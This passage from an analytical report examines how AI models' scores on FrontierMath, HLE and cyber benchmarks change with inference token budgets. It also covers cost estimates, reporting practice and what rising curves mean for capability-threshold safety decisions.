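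log₁₀(T / 64,000) = 8 / (9 − 3) = 1.33

This puts the crossing at about 1.4 million tokens. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on the difference between two slopes, each with its own error. If B gained 7 points per tenfold increase, the curves would cross at 6.4 million tokens, and an evaluator with a 5-million cap would not observe the crossing.

Real models' curves probably cross too. For each of their six models, McFadyen and colleagues recorded the onset, which is the budget at which the score first passes 5%, and the score at the cap. They then calculated the rank correlation of each with release date. Six models make 15 pairs, so each correlation can be converted into a count of pairs. On FrontierMath, the newer model had the later onset in 5 pairs but the lower final score in only 1, so in at least four pairs the newer model started behind and finished ahead. The same reasoning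 gives at least two crossings on HLE. Passing 5% on FrontierMath takes only 7 successes in a model's 120 runs, so chance may have decided some of these early leads.

### How the curves changed with release date

The table sets these two correlations beside the one for slope, given earlier, as counts of pairs with the correlations in brackets.

| The newer model of the pair… | FrontierMath | HLE |
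|---|---|---|
| scored higher at the cap | 14 of 15 (0.87) | 13 of 15 (0.73) |
| started scoring at a smaller budget | 10 of 15 (−0.33) | 11 of 15 (−0.47) |
| had the steeper curve after its first successes | 12 of 15 (0.60) | 8 of 15 (0.07) |

If release date were unrelated to final score, a correlation at least as strong as FrontierMath's 0.87, in either direction, would turn up about once in 60 tries, and one at least as strong as HLE's 0.73 about once in 18. The onset correlations could easily be due to chance.

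Newer models finish higher on both benchmarks. On HLE, their curves are higher than those of older models but about as steep, so a test at 64,000 tokens would show roughly the same progress between generations as a test at 5 million. On FrontierMath, the newer curves are also steeper, so the gap between generations widens as the budget grows. If an old model gains 6 points per tenfold increase in tokens and a new one gains 16, the new model's 5-point lead at 1 million tokens becomes a 15-point lead at 10 million.

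McFadyen and colleagues conclude that tests at a fixed budget may increasingly understate what new models can do. Their FrontierMath results support this, as do those on TerminalBench (a slope correlation of 0.60) and the hacking puzzles (0.94). The results on HLE, SWE-Bench Pro (0.20) and HealthBench (−0.07) give it little or no support.

### Reach, reliability and token efficiency

A model can score higher by solving new problems or by solving the old ones more often. To separate these, McFadyen and colleagues measured three quantities for each model. Reach is the share of tasks the model solved in at least two separate runs, a threshold chosen to exclude one-off luck. Reliability is the share of runs that succeeded on those tasks. Token efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needed on them.

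They then estimated how each quantity changed with release date, adjusting for how hard the other models found each task. They scaled the dates from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest, so each figure below is an estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. For HLE and FrontierMath, those models are Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026). For the hacking puzzles, they are OpenAI's o3 and Claude Mythos Preview.

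| | FrontierMath | HLE | Cyber CTFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | +63 points | +19 points | +49 points |
| Reliability | +61 points | +22 points | +22 points |
| Output tokens per solved task | −32% (not significant) | +7% (not significant) | −75% |

Newer models score higher on HLE and FrontierMath because they can solve more problems and solve them more reliably. The newest model can solve roughly 7 or 8 more of the 12 FrontierMath problems than the oldest, and its solutions are much more consistent. There is no clear evidence that it used fewer tokens on these benchmarks, but on the hacking puzzles it needed about a quarter as many as the oldest model.

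On FrontierMath, reach and reliability both improved more on the harder problems. On HLE, reach improved equally on easy and hard questions, and reliability improved almost equally.

Newer models solve harder tasks, and harder tasks take more tokens, which could make the efficiency comparison unfair to them. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the tasks that every model could solve. On HLE, 39 of the 100 questions qualified, and token use still did not change significantly. On FrontierMath, only 4 of the 12 problems qualified, too few to analyse.

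Whether an improvement counts as reach or reliability depends on the number of runs. Each model attempted each problem ten times. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its runs would get two or more successes in ten runs only 9% of the time, so the problem would usually count as out of reach. If a later model solves it in 30% of its runs, the problem would count as within reach 85% of the time. The improvement would then appear in the table as a gain in reach, although the older model could already solve the problem occasionally. With 100 runs per problem, much of this improvement would count as reliability instead.

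Newer models also relied less on repeated guessing. Among HLE runs that eventually succeeded, the newest model needed about 45% fewer submissions than the oldest to reach its first correct answer. Published HLE scores are based on one submission, so part of the progress they show between generations comes from newer models solving on the first try questions that older models solved on the third or fourth.

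### Whether the plateau keeps moving outwards

If each generation of models makes better use of long runs, the budget at which a curve flattens should grow from one generation to the next. Noam Brown takes roughly this position in a 2026 talk that called for curves in place of single scores. According to the abstract, performance depends increasingly on test-time compute (another term for inference compute) as models become more capable, and longer chains of thought, scaffolds and groups of cooperating agents are ways to raise scores by using more compute. The abstract contains no measurements, so support for the trend has to come from elsewhere.

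The FrontierMath results give some support to the idea that newer models plateau at higher token budgets. The curves of the two oldest models had flattened by 10 million tokens, while those of the four newer ones mostly had not, though each curve is based on only a handful of runs. The HLE results do not support the idea. With feedback, the oldest model's score was still rising at 5 million tokens, while that of GPT-5.4, the newest, had flattened. A model can also plateau at a lower budget because it has already completed most of the task, as Mythos Preview did on the simulated network attack.

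Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, proposes an explanation for why some models keep improving and others stop. Labs train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to correct answers on problems it attempted. Suppose the longest chain of reasoning in that training was 100,000 tokens. In one kind of scaling, extra tokens help the finished model only up to that length. In the other, which he calls compute extrapolation, they keep helping beyond it, even at a million or a billion tokens. He thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 scaled only in the first way, and that labs began to master extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

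One freakishly long training task shouldn't count as experience with long tasks. Tillman therefore measures from N, the per-task compute level at or below which 99% of the training compute was spent. He then describes extrapolation by two numbers. His "ceiling" is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, so it is an amount of compute and not a score. His slope, p, is the share of the expected gain that actually arrives beyond N. If f(T) is the curve fitted to results below N, then

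score at T = f(N) + p · [f(T) − f(N)]

Suppose a model scores 40% at N, the fitted curve predicts 50% at 10N, and the model scores 46%. Then p is 6/10, or 0.6. But p depends on the fit. A curve that bends slightly might match the same data below N and predict 47% at 10N, which would make p about 0.86.

The dates fit his account. The two models that flattened on FrontierMath came out in May and August 2025, and the four that mostly kept rising came out between November 2025 and March 2026. But the evidence is thin, and, as Tillman acknowledges, outsiders don't know how much compute labs spend per task in training. A 10-million-token run could be far beyond N for one model and within it for another, so the same curve would show extrapolation in one case and ordinary scaling in the other. HLE doesn't show the pattern, though its runs had no tools and a cap on each call, which may have stopped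 models from using long reasoning.

### Training compute or inference compute

Where gains come from also matters for cost, because a lab pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses OpenAI's published charts to compare scaling inference with scaling reinforcement learning. On AIME, a competition mathematics test, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Charts for later models fit this ratio. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens.

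Early on, the poor exchange rate added little expense because labs had spent so little on reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that this spending had grown about a millionfold by November 2025 while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He expected cheap gains to end after another jump or two, after which longer, more expensive runs would be the main way to turn compute into performance.

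In his figures, AIME scores rise from 20% to 80% with 100 times the compute, a slope of 30 points per tenfold increase. The six models' slopes averaged 11.7 on FrontierMath and 6.3 on HLE. At those rates, the same 60-point rise would take about 135,000 times the compute on FrontierMath and about 3 billion times on HLE. The comparison is loose, since AIME is a far easier test and the token counts differ, but it suggests that the factor of 100 is specific to tests like AIME.

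A more basic weakness of his exchange rate is that it holds only where the older model's curve is still rising. If GPT-5 has flattened on FrontierMath, ten times as many tokens won't bring it up to GPT-5.4, and neither will any larger number. The ratio then leaves out a benefit of better training, which raises the score at which the curve levels off.

Shifts along the token axis are also ambiguous. On a straight line with a slope of 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, matching an older model's scores with a third of the tokens is the same as scoring 14 points higher with equal tokens. A chart can't show whether o3 solved each problem with fewer tokens or solved more problems. On HLE and FrontierMath, where McFadyen and colleagues could check task by task, the newer models mostly solved more problems.

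Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes two other points in reply to Ord. The price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so an expensive result may soon be cheap. The data on reinforcement learning are also thin, and labs have probably become more efficient at it since o1 and o3. Epoch AI accepts much of his analysis, including that extra inference often seems the more efficient choice for tasks a model can solve at all.

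*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also objects that the cost of running models can rise for two different reasons. Suppose a model does a job worth $100 of human labour for $5, and its successor does a job worth $400 for $20. The cost has quadrupled but is still 5% of the human cost, so the successor is just doing bigger jobs. If the successor instead needs $80 for the $400 job, the share rises to 20%. Redwood Research reserves the term "inference scaling" for this second pattern, the only one that brings AI closer to being more expensive than people.

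Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the bigger-jobs kind, with exceptions such as the methods behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they are not evidence for it. One could test the claim by checking whether the cost of agents' tasks grows faster than their length. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which introduces Ord's essays, summarises one of them as finding that costs "may be growing even faster", which would be evidence against Redwood Research's view.

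The questions in a fixed benchmark such as HLE don't get bigger, so raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens always means paying more for the same task. Whether the extra spending is worthwhile depends on what it would cost to have a person do the task.

### What to report

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of compute, document the protocol, and compare model generations at matched budgets within a large shared range. The table gives an example of such a report for model B, with invented figures for five runs on each of 100 HLE questions.

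| Item | Entry for model B |
|---|---|
| Range tested | 16,000 to 5 million total tokens per run; older turns summarised past 130,000 |
| Score at matched budgets | 36% at 64,000, 47% at 1 million, 53% at 5 million |
| Local slope at the cap | 8.6 points per tenfold increase, from 13 late successes on 8 questions |
| Runs still active | 90 of 500 at 2.5 million tokens, 40 of which reached the cap |
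| Submission rules | Unlimited, no feedback, any correct answer counts; 44% if only the last one counts |
| Cost | $4 per run on average, $2,000 in all |
| Status | Lower bound: the curve was still rising at the cap |

The matched budgets should include the budget most often used in published results, so that readers can compare the scores with older ones, and the largest budget at which every model was tested. If one lab tested its new model up to 50 million tokens and others stopped at 5 million, only the scores up to 5 million belong in a ranking, though the rest of the curve is still worth printing.

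The cost entry should cover more than the model's own tokens. METR (2026) argues that spending should include everything, such as the cost of running experiments. On HLE, grading also adds to the cost, since a run with ten submissions needs ten grades. The token counts in the AISI study exclude the grader.

The last line of the table gives the interpretation of the score. The evaluator has shown that model B can score at least 53% under these rules. If the curve had flattened with many runs still active, the evaluator could instead call 53% an estimate of the ceiling under this protocol. If it had flattened because nearly every run had ended, the evaluator should note that in the entry.

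Published evaluations rarely report this much detail. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues surveyed, 42 omit the token budget, 34 omit the number of runs per task, and 28 omit the number of submissions.

Sources report token limits more often for FrontierMath than for HLE. Nine of the twelve FrontierMath sources in the survey give a limit, and all nine come from Epoch AI. The other three include announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic. Only two of the nine HLE sources give a limit: the original HLE paper (8,192 output tokens) and Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking. Without token limits, readers cannot plot even a rough curve of score against inference budget.

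### What a full sweep of HLE costs

A full HLE sweep runs each of the 2,500 questions once with up to 5 million tokens, or at most 12.5 billion tokens in total. The price per token depends on how many tokens the model writes and how many it rereads. In the survey, AISI's hacking runs cost up to $60 with 50 million tokens, and its simulated network attacks cost about $80 with up to 100 million. These figures suggest a price of $0.80 to $1.20 per million tokens for long runs.

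HLE runs may cost more per token. As calculated earlier, the model writes about 324,000 tokens in a 5-million-token run and rereads the rest. The lower two rows of the table assume $25 per million tokens written and either $0.50 or $5 per million reread, depending on whether the provider discounts text it has already processed.

| Assumption | One full-length run | All 2,500 questions, once | Five runs per question |
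|---|---|---|---|
| Same price per token as AISI's cyber runs | $4 to $6 | $10,000 to $15,000 | $50,000 to $75,000 |
| Assumed prices, discount on rereading | $10 | $26,000 | $130,000 |
| Assumed prices, no discount | $32 | $79,000 | $394,000 |

These are maximum costs for one model. In the AISI study, only 2% to 4% of HLE runs used their whole token budget, so the actual cost would be much lower. A single call that writes 64,000 tokens costs $1.60 at the assumed price, or $4,000 for the whole exam. With the discount, the long sweep costs at most six or seven times as much as this usual test, although its token budget is 78 times larger.

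One sweep is enough to draw the whole curve, and it is a better use of runs than repeating a few questions many times. Running all 2,500 questions once takes as many runs as running 100 questions 25 times each, but the standard error from the choice of questions is at most 1 point instead of 5.

FrontierMath is cheaper to sweep because it is smaller. Running its 338 problems at 10 million tokens each would take 3.4 billion tokens, or roughly $2,700 to $4,100 at AISI's rates. The obstacle is access, since only twelve problems are public.

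### What a safety decision can take from a rising curve

AI companies use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, often by comparing a score with a threshold. When the score is still rising at the budget cap, a result above the threshold shows that the model has crossed it, and more compute wouldn't change that, but a result below shows only that the model falls short at that budget.

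Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve half of a set of hacking tasks (invented figures). Its model solves 41% with runs that cost $60, and the score is rising by 6 points per tenfold increase in spending. If someone spent $6,000 per task, two tenfold increases later, a straight line would put the model at 53%. The straight line may be wrong, but the model stays under 50% at that budget only if its slope averages less than 4.5 points per tenfold increase. The company then has to argue for that specific claim, and it can test part of it by running a sample of tasks at $600 each.

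Tillman expects compute extrapolation to make tests of dangerous capabilities much harder. A lab knows roughly how far it has to test if gains stop near the amounts of compute seen in training, but if they continue, no affordable test can show what a user with a larger budget could get. Brown wants companies to update their preparedness frameworks, the documents that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic high-compute use.

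Scores at small budgets matter too. McFadyen and colleagues point out that they indicate what almost anyone could do, while scores at large budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could do. If a model crosses the threshold only at $6,000 per task, fewer people could use the capability than if it crosses at $6. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences for governance depend on whether developers spend the extra inference compute on serving users or inside the lab as part of training. High prices also offer only temporary protection if Epoch AI is right about how fast they fall.

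Submission rules should match the threat being assessed. An attacker probing a computer system learns immediately whether an attempt worked, so the curve with feedback is the relevant one. Someone asking expert questions with no way to check the answers is closer to the condition without feedback, where HLE's gain beyond the usual budget was 8.3 points, compared with 15.5 with feedback. HLE and FrontierMath don't measure dangerous skills, but their results suggest that a short test of those skills could also understate a model's ability, and by very different amounts in different subjects.

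### Limiting budgets to what a human would cost

There is a reasonable case against ever-larger budgets. An evaluator has to stop somewhere, and with enough independent tries a model may solve almost anything by luck. A score also has little economic meaning if obtaining it costs more than hiring an expert. On this view, the natural limit is the cost of having a person do the task.

METR describes a measure built on this idea, the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a human given the same money. METR thinks that on most tasks today, agents do better with small budgets and humans with large ones, so the two performance curves cross, and the horizon is the budget where they cross. The measure has no finite value once the agent does better at every budget, and it is unstable where the two curves have similar slopes.

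A human-cost limit could also make budgets larger. In Epoch AI's test of human teams on FrontierMath, the average team spent about 22.5 hours of labour and solved 19% of 23 problems, or about 5 hours per solved problem. At an assumed $100 an hour, each solution cost around $500, while a 10-million-token run costs perhaps $8 to $12. The limit would therefore allow more than 400 million tokens per problem, over forty times the AISI study's cap for FrontierMath. The models and the teams worked on different problems, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

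On HLE, the limit might fall close to the budget that McFadyen and colleagues used. If an expert in the right field needs ten minutes per question, the answer costs about $17 at the same wage, while a full 5-million-token run costs $4 to $32. Finding the right expert for each of more than a hundred subjects would add to the cost of the human answers.

Evaluators may also cap a test for practical reasons. According to METR, AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens on its cyber tests because, without it, models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they could manage.

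For safety, though, an expert's wage is the wrong limit. Someone planning a crime may be unable to hire an expert at any price, and may be willing to pay more for a model than the expert would have charged. A human-cost limit also can't apply to a problem that no person has solved. An evaluator can instead run the test as far as the budget allows and mark the human cost on the curve. A buyer can then use the score at that mark, and a safety team can use the slope at the end of the curve.
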